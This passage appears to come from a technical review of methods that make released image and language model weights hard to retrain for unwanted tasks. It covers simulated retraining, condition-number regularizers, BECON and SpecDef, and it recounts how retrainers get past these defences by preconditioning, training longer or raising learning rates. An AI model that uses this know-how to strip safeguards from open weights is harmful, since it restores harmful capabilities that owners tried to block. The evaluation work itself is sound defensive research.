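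where $d$ measures distance. If the backbone puts bears close together and far from dresses, one bear is enough. If it scatters bears among the other classes, the prototype says little about where the next bear will land.

Zheng and colleagues tested four few-shot learners. ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, which fits a linear classifier to the features, started from a pretrained ResNet-18. CoOp and Tip-Adapter started from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and sentences into comparable vectors. CLIP can label a picture without labelled examples by finding the nearest sentence, such as "a photo of a wolf". CoOp trains the wording of the sentences, and Tip-Adapter adds a small module based on the labelled pictures. Both normally keep CLIP's weights fixed, but the researchers let them change the weights because the methods would otherwise have had little chance of overcoming the intervention.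 The researchers also tried ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP.

### Making the backbone a poor start

The method uses the two-level objective described earlier, with a few-shot learner $F$ as the simulated retrainer. The outer loop changes the backbone $\theta$ to minimize

$$L_w(\tilde\theta)-L_u(\tilde\theta),\qquad \tilde\theta=F(\theta)$$

As in reversed MAML, the owner measures both losses after the simulated retraining, so the outer loop also protects a few-shot learner's ability to learn the wanted classes.

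In the ResNet-18 experiments, each simulated task had one unwanted class and four wanted ones. The learner took 20 training steps per task, and the outer loop took 200 steps of 20 tasks each. This added up to 80,000 simulated training steps, which took about an hour and a half on one graphics card.

The loss on the unwanted classes can rise without limit, which made some of Deng and colleagues' early runs diverge. Zheng and colleagues keep the damage small by stopping early. From the versions the outer loop produces, they choose the one whose drop in accuracy on the wanted classes is closest to two percentage points.

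### Results for four few-shot learners

The main measure is the drop ratio, which is the fall in accuracy on the unwanted classes divided by the fall on the wanted ones. In an example from the paper, accuracy on devices, the unwanted classes, fell from 92% to 66%, while accuracy on birds fell by three points and on dogs by two. The drop ratio would be about 10, which is the 26-point fall on devices divided by the average fall of 2.5 points on birds and dogs.

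The researchers grouped related classes into superclasses and blocked one superclass at a time. On ImageNet they used ten groups of 38 classes, and on CIFAR-100 the dataset's own twenty groups of five. They reserved one group in each dataset for choosing settings. The table gives average drop ratios over nine of the others. The "no simulation" column gives results for the same objective when both losses are measured without first training a copy.

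| Few-shot learner | Dataset | Raised loss on unwanted classes only | No simulation | Learning to Obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet, 1 picture per class | ImageNet | 1.10 | 3.77 | 4.42 |
| ProtoNet, 5 pictures | ImageNet | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| MetaOptNet, 1 picture | ImageNet | 1.95 | 8.65 | 8.85 |
| MetaOptNet, 5 pictures | ImageNet | 1.94 | 10.11 | 13.40 |
| CLIP fine-tuning, 5 pictures | ImageNet | 2.80 | 2.32 | 7.65 |
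| CLIP fine-tuning, 5 pictures | CIFAR-100 | 1.48 | 6.57 | 11.99 |
| CoOp, 5 pictures | ImageNet | 1.19 | 2.73 | 4.58 |
| CoOp, 5 pictures | CIFAR-100 | 1.80 | 6.15 | 6.73 |
| Tip-Adapter, 5 pictures | ImageNet | 2.16 | 2.75 | 5.86 |
| Tip-Adapter, 5 pictures | CIFAR-100 | 2.08 | 4.43 | 10.16 |

Raising the loss on the unwanted classes alone often damages performance on all classes about equally, which gives a ratio near 1. Adding the loss on the wanted classes accounts for much of the improvement. Simulating the few-shot learner more than triples the ratio for CLIP fine-tuning on ImageNet but makes almost no difference for MetaOptNet with one picture per class.

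The ratios vary a lot around these averages. When the unwanted classes were buildings and other structures, ProtoNet with five pictures had a ratio of 0.05, so the intervention hurt the wanted classes about twenty times as much as the unwanted ones. For CoOp on CIFAR-100, the average falls from 6.73 to 4.80 once it includes all nineteen superclasses.

The ratios are also easy to misread. The 7.65 corresponds to a loss of about 15 points on the unwanted classes when accuracy on the wanted classes falls by two points, though Zheng and colleagues at one point describe it as a 7.65% loss of accuracy. MetaOptNet's accuracy on the wanted classes never fell by two points within 200 steps, so its ratios have a smaller denominator and can be high without a larger loss on the unwanted classes.

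The researchers also compared their method with selective synaptic dampening, a removal method that shrinks the weights most important to the unwanted data. With five pictures per class on CIFAR-100, dampening had a ratio of about 1.1 for CLIP fine-tuning. With twenty pictures it reached 2.98, while Learning to Obstruct reached 20.04. They suspect that dampening suffers because it was not designed for so few pictures, so the comparison is better evidence about this setting than about removal in general.

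### Attributes of faces

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Zheng and colleagues blocked yes-or-no attributes such as baldness or blond hair. They measured AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random face with the attribute higher than a random face without it, so 50% is chance. In their example, AUROC for baldness fell from 77% to 63%, while AUROC for hats and glasses fell by no more than two points.

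The reported average drop ratio over eleven attributes is 8.04, but the listed values average 6.59. The printed figure seems to be the sum divided by nine, the number of superclasses in the other experiments. The same error affects the two baselines, so the method still outperforms them. Pale skin had a ratio of 31.64, and the other ten attributes average only 4.08. Grey hair had a ratio of 0.08, so the intervention barely blocked it.

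### More pictures or more training

In another set of tests, the unwanted classes were ImageNet mammals and the retrainer had more resources than the simulated retrainer. The table gives the drop ratios.

| Few-shot learner | As simulated | 20 pictures per class instead of 5 | Twice the epochs | Four times the epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP fine-tuning | 9.93 | 2.82 | 3.06 | 3.64 |
| CoOp | 6.15 | 2.32 | 4.66 | 1.99 |
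| Tip-Adapter | 5.92 | 3.76 | 2.68 | 3.16 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a retrainer needs much more data or computation to recover even part of the lost accuracy. This seems to overstate how well the method works. Fifteen extra pictures per class are not hard to find, and for a two-point drop in accuracy they would cut the loss on mammals from about 20 points to about 6. Doubling the epochs helped almost as much. By the paper's rough timings, that would lengthen ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet from 20 minutes to 40, while the intervention took the owner about four and a half hours.

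The experiments do not measure relearn time or use more than twenty pictures per class, although ImageNet has at least several hundred for each. They also do not compare the altered backbone with a fresh network, which would probably do very badly with five pictures per class. Someone whose retrained model recognises 66% of devices instead of 92% still gains a great deal from the released weights.

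The method is less sensitive to the choice of few-shot learner. When the owner simulated ordinary fine-tuning and the retrainer used Tip-Adapter, the ratio was 7.33, higher than the 5.92 when the owner simulated Tip-Adapter itself. The ratio ranged from 4.16 to 9.93 across the nine combinations.

### What "held-out" can mean

In all these experiments, the intervention and the test used the same unwanted classes. For the ResNet-18, the owner used 70% of the pictures in each class, and the few-shot learner and the test used the other 30%. For CLIP, the data for the intervention, retraining and testing all contained every class. In the ResNet-18 tests, the classes that Zheng and colleagues call novel are new only to the few-shot learner, which first trains on other classes.

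A result on "unseen" or "held-out" material can therefore mean several things:

- **New pictures.** The intervention used the class, but the retrainer has different pictures of it.
- **Classes new to the network.** The original network never trained on the class, but the intervention used it.
- **Classes new to the intervention.** The intervention used other unwanted classes but no pictures of this one.

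Only the last kind is a held-out class as defined at the start. The other two tests are useful, but they assume that the owner can list every unwanted class and collect pictures of it.

*Learning to Obstruct* tests on new pictures, as Deng and colleagues report doing with SOPHON. SOPHON's unwanted datasets were also mostly new to the network, although ImageNette and CIFAR-10 both contain trucks and dogs (garbage trucks and spaniels in ImageNette). *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* also starts from networks trained on ImageNet and blocks two other datasets, Stanford Cars (car models) and Country211 (photographs labelled by country). When *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* changes the retrainer's data for classifiers, it uses other pictures of the same unwanted classes.

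A brief search found no published classifier study that blocks some unwanted classes and then tests related ones left out of the intervention. Koh and colleagues come fairly close, since the resistance from gradient collision partly carried over to STL-10 and SVHN. But they did not test a harmless new task for comparison, so the network may simply have become worse at learning anything new.

On CelebA, blocking blond hair also tended to block brown hair, even though the outer loop was designed to keep brown hair easy to learn. Grey hair and baldness were linked in a similar way. This suggests that resistance can spread between attributes that depend on the same features. It is weak evidence for held-out classes, though, because brown hair was part of the intervention as a wanted attribute. The two hair colour labels are also related by definition, since someone with blond hair usually doesn't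 have brown hair.

For language models, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* proposes the missing held-out test to check its generalisation condition. The owner would leave one kind of harmful question, such as questions about animal abuse, out of the intervention and then retrain the model on that kind.

### A test on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100's superclasses make it easy to set up a similar test for classifiers. The large carnivores superclass contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. Suppose the owner wants to block all five but has pictures of only three.

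1. Train a network on 93 classes, leaving out the five carnivores and two unrelated harmless classes, such as tulips and bottles.
2. Run the intervention with bears, leopards and lions as the unwanted classes and the 93 as the wanted ones.
3. Add new rows to the head for tigers and wolves, retrain on them together with the wanted classes, and count the steps until test accuracy on them reaches a set target.
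4. Do the same for tulips and bottles, starting from another copy of the altered network.
5. Repeat the retraining with the network from step 1 and with a fresh network.

The network from step 1 has never seen any of the seven classes, so it also serves as the reference model.

The held-out classes, tulips and bottles, have to stay out of the intervention entirely so that they can be used to test how the backbone handles harmless classes nobody thought to protect. The wanted classes in Learning to Obstruct are a weak control for this because the outer loop trains the backbone to keep them learnable. Good accuracy on them shows only that this training worked.

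The table shows four possible outcomes. All the relearn times are invented, and each is the number of steps needed to reach the same accuracy.

| Network | Bears, leopards, lions | Tigers, wolves (held-out) | Tulips, bottles (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| A: no carry-over | 1,000 | 115 | 92 |
| B: general loss of trainability | 1,000 | 1,100 | 900 |
| C: targeted resistance | 1,000 | 550 | 95 |
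| D: a mixture | 1,000 | 660 | 360 |

All four networks look equally good on the classes used in the intervention. B has the longest relearn time on the held-out classes, ten times the original, but it also takes ten times as long to learn tulips and bottles, so it has just become slow to learn anything new. Scaling up the weights before batch normalization could have this effect. Network C is slower to learn tigers and wolves but learns the harmless classes at almost the original speed, which is what the owner wants.

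Dividing one slowdown by the other makes the comparison easier. Let $t_h$ and $t_c$ be the relearn times for the held-out and control classes before the intervention, and $t_h'$ and $t_c'$ the times afterwards. The selectivity is

$$\frac{t_h'/t_h}{t_c'/t_c}$$

Selectivity is 1 for B, about 4.7 for C and 1.5 for D. In D, tigers and wolves take six times as long to learn as before and harmless classes take four times as long, so most of the apparent resistance is general damage. A's selectivity is also about 1, but its held-out slowdown is barely above 1, while B's is 10, so selectivity needs to be read alongside the held-out slowdown.

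A single run would be unreliable because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class. An accuracy near 70% therefore has a standard error of almost five percentage points, enough to change the step at which a network reaches the target. Averaging over all ten ways to leave out two carnivores would reduce this noise. Comparing them would also show how much the result depends on resemblance between classes, since a leopard is more like a tiger than a wolf.

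Tulips may also respond differently from carnivores to any intervention, perhaps because recognising them depends more on colour. A second experiment could reverse the roles by blocking three kinds of flower, testing the other two, and using two carnivores as the control. If each intervention mainly slows learning of the superclass it targets, a difference between flowers and carnivores can't explain both results.

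Carry-over may be hard to achieve even within a superclass. The 93 wanted classes include foxes, which resemble wolves. A method that keeps foxes easy to learn will probably preserve many of the features a retrainer needs for wolves.

### Withholding facts from the retraining

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran a related test on language models. They applied a removal method to a whole set of facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked multiple-choice questions about the remaining fifth. They therefore withheld facts from the retraining, whereas the CIFAR-100 test withholds classes from the intervention.

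The test depends on the facts being independent. Learning when one event happened shouldn't help a model guess the date of another, so if its answers about the withheld facts improve, the information was probably still in its weights. For facts learned in the original training, models altered by each of the three removal methods recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the untouched model reached after the same retraining. The methods were used at settings where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material.

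Facts that the researchers had added were easier to remove. They trained a model on randomly generated names and birth years, then removed this information. Two of the three methods now had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, and guessing among four answers gives 25%. If the model answered nearly every question correctly before removal, those two methods had removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger caution that tests on recently added facts may therefore make removal look more reliable than it is.

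Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments on removed airplane pictures are the nearest equivalent for classifiers, but pictures of one class are much less independent of each other than random birthdays are.

Making retraining difficult can also interfere with Deeb and Roger's test. If a network learns badly from the facts or pictures the retrainer has, it may not recover the withheld ones even though it still contains the information. Deeb and Roger checked this with RepNoise, a defence meant to make language models hard to fine-tune. After they searched more widely over learning rates and training lengths, fine-tuning recovered as much accuracy in the protected model as in the original.

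## Slowing retraining through the shape of the loss

Simulated retraining can find starting weights that work badly for the unwanted classes, but it doesn't explain why they work badly. Amber Yijia Zheng and Raymond Yeh, who co-wrote *Learning to Obstruct*, addressed this question in a later paper with two colleagues, *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. It explains what makes retraining slow in a simple case, where the retrainer fits a new head to frozen features. The speed of gradient descent then depends largely on the condition number, which the owner can calculate and change.

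### Steep and flat directions

The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves around a set of weights. Suppose the loss has the same curvature everywhere:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*)$$

Here $w^*$ is the best set of weights. The loss curves sharply along some eigenvectors of the Hessian and is nearly flat along others. If the curvature along an eigenvector is $\lambda$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$.

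The steepest direction limits the learning rate, because at any rate above $2/\lambda_{\max}$ the error there grows with every step. A rate that is safe for the steepest direction may be far too low for the flattest one, where the weights then barely move. The condition number measures the mismatch:

$$\kappa=\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

The best fixed learning rate is $2/(\lambda_{\max}+\lambda_{\min})$, at which the errors in the steepest and flattest directions shrink equally fast. Each step multiplies their size by

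$$\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}$$

With curvatures of 10 and 1, for example, the best learning rate is 2/11, and each step leaves 9/11 of the error. The next table shows how many steps gradient descent needs to cut the error to a hundredth of its starting value.

| Condition number | Error left after each step | Steps for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 230 |
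| 1,000 | 0.998 | 2,300 |

Unless $\kappa$ is small, this retrainer needs about $2.3\kappa$ steps, so an owner who makes $\kappa$ ten times larger makes it ten times slower. Momentum weakens the effect. With well-chosen settings, the number of steps grows with the square root of $\kappa$, so at $\kappa=1{,}000$ the retrainer needs roughly a hundred steps instead of 2,300.

### What counts as immunized

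The paper calls a network immunized if it is hard to adapt to the unwanted task but still good for the wanted one. Its theory covers a very simple network, in which the feature extractor is a square matrix $\theta$ that turns a picture $x$ into the features $\theta^\top x$. The retrainer trains only the head, using squared error.

Let $X_u$ be a matrix with one unwanted picture in each row, and let $K_u=X_u^\top X_u$. This matrix records how the pictures vary and which pixels vary together. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian for the new head is

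$$H_u(\theta)=\theta^\top K_u\,\theta$$

The wanted pictures have a matrix $K_w$ and a Hessian $H_w(\theta)$ of the same form. The network is immunized if it meets three conditions:

- The condition number of $H_u(\theta)$ is much larger than that of $K_u$, so a head trains much more slowly on the features than on the raw pixels.
- The condition number of $H_w(\theta)$ is no larger than that of $K_w$.
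- The network can still reach about the same loss on the wanted task.

The last condition holds in the linear case if $\theta$ is invertible, because the head can then compensate for anything the extractor does. The comparison with raw pixels resembles the comparison with a fresh network, since a retrainer can always discard the extractor. The definition doesn't set a threshold for "much larger".

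Labels don't appear in $K_u$, so the owner needs pictures of the unwanted classes but not their labels. For the same reason, two tasks on the same inputs, such as predicting profession and gender from the biographies Henderson and colleagues used, have the same Hessian, so no extractor can make one slower to learn than the other. SOPHON's inverse cross-entropy doesn't have this limit.

### When the data allow both goals

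An example with two features shows how much depends on the data. Suppose the wanted pictures vary a hundred times as much in the first feature as in the second, so $K_w$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The owner picks an extractor that shrinks the first feature to a tenth of its size. This divides the first entry by 100, so the condition number for the wanted task falls from 100 to 1. The table shows what the same extractor does to three possible unwanted datasets.

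| Diagonal of $K_u$ | $\kappa$ before | $\kappa$ after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 230 | 23,000 |
| 4, 1 | 4 | 25 | 9 | 58 |
| 100, 1 | 100 | 1 | 230 | 1 |

The intervention works very well when the unwanted pictures vary mostly where the wanted ones don't. It fails when both vary in the same way, because whatever helps one task then helps the other. The paper attributes this to the angles between the main directions of $K_w$ and $K_u$, and notes that no extractor can fully achieve both goals if those directions line up in order of size. In the second row of the table they line up, but the unwanted task still becomes six times slower, so the relative sizes matter as well as the directions.

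A short calculation gives the exact limit. For any direction $v$, compare how much the unwanted and the wanted pictures vary along it, $v^\top K_u v/v^\top K_w v$, and let $\rho_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest values of this ratio. The extractor can't change these two numbers, so for every invertible $\theta$

$$\kappa(H_u)\le\frac{\rho_{\max}}{\rho_{\min}}\,\kappa(H_w)$$

In the first row, the ratio runs from 0.01 to 100, and the limit is 10,000 times the condition number for the wanted task. The extractor in the example reaches this limit, as does any extractor that makes the wanted pictures vary equally in all directions. The owner can compute such an extractor from the wanted pictures alone, but it doesn't distinguish an unwanted class from a harmless new one, so it lacks the selectivity that the CIFAR-100 test would measure.

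The limit may be low for classes from the same dataset. The pixels in photographs of trucks and of cars probably vary in similar ways, with overall brightness among the largest differences within each class.

The paper also gives a formula for the singular values of $H_u(\theta)$, but it is exact only in special cases. For example, if $K_u$ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the extractor doubles the first feature, the formula gives 8 and 2. The actual values are about 8.6 and 1.4, so the condition number is 6.2, not the 4 that the formula implies. The error doesn't affect the method, which works with the Hessian directly.

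### The two regularizers

In principle, the owner could use gradient descent on the condition numbers themselves. The researchers instead use two regularizers, which are extra terms in the training loss. For a matrix $S$ with $k$ nonzero singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_k$, the terms amount to

$$R_{\text{well}}=\tfrac12\Big(\sigma_1^2-\tfrac1k\sum_i\sigma_i^2\Big),\qquad R_{\text{ill}}=\frac{2}{\tfrac1k\sum_i\sigma_i^2-\sigma_k^2}$$

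when $S$ has full rank. The first, which comes from earlier work by Nenov and colleagues, compares the largest squared value with the average. It is zero when all the values are equal, so minimizing it lowers the condition number. The second is new. It becomes small when the smallest squared value is far below the average, so minimizing it raises the condition number.

If the singular values are 4 and 2, then $\kappa=2$, $R_{\text{well}}=3$, and $R_{\text{ill}}=1/3$. If they change to 5 and 1, $\kappa$ rises to 5, $R_{\text{well}}$ rises to 6, and $R_{\text{ill}}$ falls to 1/6. $R_{\text{ill}}$ also depends on scale. Doubling the original values to 8 and 4 reduces it to 1/12, although $\kappa$ is still 2, so a small $R_{\text{ill}}$ doesn't prove that the condition number is large.

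The owner then trains the network to minimize

$$L_w+\lambda_w R_{\text{well}}(H_w)+\lambda_u R_{\text{ill}}(H_u)$$

where $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_u$ set the strength of each term. Before each step, the algorithm multiplies the gradient of each regularizer by the inverse of the matching $K$. With this correction, the researchers prove that a small enough step on either regularizer moves its condition number in the intended direction, provided that the largest or smallest singular value is unique. They point out that the proof treats each regularizer separately. The algorithm applies both together with the gradient of the ordinary loss, and one can undo the progress of another if the owner chooses the strengths badly.

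### Linear models

The first test used a dataset of house prices with 79 features per house. The wanted task was to predict plot size and the unwanted task was to predict sale price, using different houses for each. The researchers also ran 90 tests on MNIST, one for every ordered pair of digits. In each test, the wanted task was to decide whether an image showed the first digit, and the unwanted task was to decide whether it showed the second.

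Three other methods serve as comparisons. One minimizes only $R_{\text{ill}}$ and ignores the wanted task. IMMA, which Zheng and Yeh designed for image generators, uses two loops and simulates retraining. The third applies gradient descent directly to the difference between the two condition numbers. The table gives each condition number as a multiple of its value for the raw inputs. The final figure for each dataset is the relative immunization ratio, which is the unwanted multiple divided by the wanted one.

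| Method | Houses: unwanted | wanted | ratio | MNIST: unwanted | wanted | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{ill}}$ only | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Direct descent | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 69.7 |
| Both regularizers | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 | 6.3 | 0.15 | 70.0 |

Minimizing only $R_{\text{ill}}$ made the unwanted task the hardest but made the wanted task almost as hard. The full method separated the two on both datasets and succeeded for all 90 pairs of digits. Direct descent failed for 32 pairs, and its average ratio on MNIST varied widely between runs.

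The ratio overstates how much the retrainer is slowed, because it also rises when the wanted task gets easier. Where the ratio was 356, the unwanted task's condition number rose 19-fold and the wanted task became about 19 times easier. Direct descent reached a ratio of 92.6 on the house prices while making the unwanted task only one and a half times harder. Relearn time depends on the rise in the unwanted task's condition number, which was about sixfold for the full method on MNIST.

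### Deep networks

The researchers also applied the regularizers to a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet, for which the proofs no longer hold. In the Hessian, the networks' features replace the linear features. The owner trained only the last two convolutional blocks of the ResNet and the last block of the transformer. The unwanted datasets were Stanford Cars and Country211. The table compares each treated network with its original version. On ImageNet, the original ResNet scored 68.2% and the original transformer scored 81.8%.

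| Network | Unwanted dataset | $\kappa$, unwanted | $\kappa$, wanted | Ratio | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Stanford Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 | 65.0 |
| ViT | Stanford Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 | 82.8 |
| ViT | Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 | 83.2 |

The effect on the ResNet is modest. By the formula for gradient descent, a condition number 2.4 times as large means about 2.4 times as many steps, and the owner gives up almost six points of accuracy for this. The regularizers' intended effect doesn't explain all of that loss, because the three other methods lost four to five points in the same setting. In the Stanford Cars tests, all four methods slightly raised the transformer's accuracy, which suggests that the gain came from the extra training on ImageNet rather than from anything specific to this method.

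When the researchers trained new heads on Stanford Cars, the heads on their treated networks learned most slowly, with lower test accuracy than those on the other networks. The lower accuracy could be due to slow learning or worse features, and only training until every curve leveled off would distinguish these explanations.

The condition numbers are rough because, to save memory, the researchers estimated them from groups of 100 pictures and averaged the results over 20 groups. A hundred pictures can span at most 100 of a ResNet-18's 512 feature directions, so each estimate leaves out most of them, possibly including the flattest. Comparison with the original network is also an easier test than the paper's own definition, which requires the features to be worse conditioned than raw pixels.

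### Rescaling the features

A retrainer who freezes the extractor can undo the owner's choice of condition number. They can run their pictures through the network, compute the matrix $K$ for the features, and multiply every feature vector by $K^{-1/2}$. The new features vary equally in all directions, so their condition number is 1. For a ResNet-18, this takes one operation on a 512 by 512 matrix and needs no labels. With squared error, the retrainer can skip gradient descent and find the best head by solving a set of linear equations.

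This kind of rescaling is a standard technique called preconditioning, which the paper discusses as related work. The extractor's changes still slow retraining after preconditioning only if they have destroyed information or made some features so small that rounding errors obscure them.

Training every layer is another way around the method. The definition and proofs cover only the head, and the method leaves the early layers of the treated ResNet and transformer unchanged.

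### Fast progress despite a large condition number

Nguyen and colleagues found a weakness in the argument itself, which holds even if the retrainer uses plain gradient descent. The theory behind the method rests on a standard bound:

$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2\le\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^t\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2$$

This is an upper bound on the error, so it limits how many steps retraining can take but doesn't set a minimum. At $\kappa=1{,}000$, the bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in distance after about 9,200 steps, although gradient descent at its best fixed learning rate needs no more than 2,300. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a large condition number is necessary but not sufficient for slow retraining.

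An example with two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the unwanted loss is $\frac12(1000a^2+b^2)$, which has a condition number of 1,000 everywhere, and the retrainer takes one step at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Released weights $(a,b)$ | Length of the gradient | Loss before | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1,000 | 500.5 | 0.499 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.499 |

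From (1, 1), a single step removes 99.9% of the loss, because nearly all of the loss came from the steep direction. From (0, 1), the same step removes 0.2%. Both retrainers end up at (0, 0.999) and still have thousands of slow steps to take along the flat direction.

The effect of those slow steps on a classifier depends on which directions separate its classes. If trucks and ships differ mainly along a steep direction, a new head may separate them in the first few steps, and the remaining slow steps will add little accuracy. The condition number measures how uneven the curvature is, but not which directions separate the classes.

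Nguyen and colleagues add the gradients to the theory. They assume that the curvature lies between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ everywhere, both positive. If $\kappa>2$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is at least $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ but below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, the loss left after $t+1$ steps has the lower bound

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L^*\ge\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t+1)}\big(L(\theta_0)-L^*\big)-c\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t-i)}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_i)\rVert^2$$

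$$c=\Big(\eta-\frac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\Big)$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. (The paper prints the sum from $i=1$, but its proof requires the first step as well.) The first term stays close to the starting loss when $\kappa$ is large. The second subtracts the squared length of every gradient that the retrainer meets on the way. An owner who wants a high remaining loss therefore needs a large condition number and short gradients.

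When retraining starts from (0, 1), the bound on the loss after one step is 0.4975, very close to the true value of 0.499. When it starts from (1, 1), the bound is about −500, which is useless because the loss can't be negative here. So the bound guarantees slow retraining only where the gradients are small.

Short gradients and a high loss are hard to combine. Under the same assumptions,

$$\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert^2\ge 2\sigma_{\min}\big(L(\theta)-L^*\big)$$

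If the loss is 2 above its minimum and $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.0001, the gradient's length is at least 0.02. An owner who wants a shorter gradient has to make the flattest direction even flatter. The assumptions don't hold in practice, because the loss of a real network curves downwards in some places and retrainers use small batches instead of the whole dataset. The bounds are therefore more useful as a guide to what an owner should aim for than as a guarantee.

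### Flattening the loss around the released weights

Nguyen and colleagues turned this into a method called BECON, which looks for a plateau, a region where the unwanted loss is high but nearly level. It moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that reduces the unwanted loss fastest:

$$\theta_{\text{pert}}=\theta-\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_u(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_u(\theta)\rVert}$$

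The owner then trains the network so that this move reduces the loss as little as possible. For small $\rho$, the reduction is about $\rho\lVert\nabla L_u\rVert$, so the method makes the gradient smaller, much as Kwa had suggested. BECON gives extra weight to the samples whose loss changes most. If one sample's loss falls by 0.2 and another's by 0.7, the default settings give the second about 73% of the weight.

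BECON also raises the condition number of the Hessian, but a language model has too many weights to compute the Hessian itself. The owner instead splits each batch of unwanted samples into small groups and computes a gradient for each group. The squared length of the longest gradient is a lower bound on the largest estimated curvature, and that of the shortest is an upper bound on the smallest nonzero one. The method lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest. With a batch of 16 samples in groups of four, the estimate uses only four gradients.

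The two parts of the method partly conflict, because one shortens the gradients on unwanted samples and the other lengthens one of them. But each covers a weakness of the other. An owner could create a plateau by dividing the unwanted loss by 1,000, which would shrink both the gradient and the curvature, but a retrainer could cancel this by multiplying the learning rate by 1,000. In the two-weight example, the steep direction beside the point (0, 1) limits this fix by ruling out any learning rate above 0.002.

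At a learning rate of 0.01, Adam would bring $b$ close to zero in a few hundred steps instead of thousands. It scales each weight's steps separately, which works so well here because the steep and flat directions in the example each belong to a single weight. This is rarely true in a real network.

Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON on language models, not on image classifiers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and measured the share of its answers to malicious questions that were harmful. Without any defence against fine-tuning, the share was 23.9%. Raising the condition number alone reduced it to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%. The plateau term therefore accounted for most of the reduction, as expected from the theory, though the crude estimate of the curvature may also have limited the effect of raising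 the condition number.

The result changes when the retrainer uses only harmful examples and trains for longer or at a higher learning rate. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers for BECON and two older defences, each from a single run.

| Retraining | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 epochs | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 epochs | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
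| 100 epochs | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 56.1 | 9.6 | 34.3 |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |

BECON almost completely blocks a short retraining at a low learning rate. Making the rate five times higher raises the share of harmful answers from 1% to 34%, and after 50 epochs half the answers are harmful. Nguyen and colleagues say that the method slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, which makes it a form of weak resistance. They also warn that protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour is very different from the samples used in the intervention, which is the same problem as with held-out classes.

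BECON would be harder to apply to a classifier than to the language models in these experiments. A language model can already express every answer, so the owner can compute the unwanted loss directly. A classifier has no output for a class it never learned, so the owner would first have to add a row to the head and flatten the loss around it. The retrainer could still start from a different row, where the gradient might not be small.

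### The limits of slowing convergence

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader objection. Domenic Rosati also led the earlier work on the four conditions for a defence. The new paper examines what an owner can achieve with any method that works by controlling how fast training converges.

According to standard theory, the owner can slow retraining in three ways: release weights near a bad local minimum, increase the distance to good weights, or increase the curvature of the loss. Rosati and colleagues doubt the first because such minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and easy to leave with a little noise. They doubt the second because a trained network usually starts close to good weights for a new task. Siddiqui and colleagues measured a different distance, from the altered weights back to the original ones.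 The remaining option is to increase the curvature, which limits the learning rate.

Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the network does. In the earlier two-weight network, which multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, the weights (2, 3) and (2000, 0.003) both multiply the input by 6. For an input of 1, the largest curvature of the squared error is $2(a^2+b^2)$, which is 26 for the first pair and 8 million for the second. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first network trains normally and the second diverges. SpecDef does the same to a few layers of a large network by multiplying their largest singular values by a factor such as 10,000 and inserting a second layer that cancels the change.

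SpecDef needs only the weights, and no samples of any class. But it slows all learning, as in row B of the invented CIFAR-100 results.

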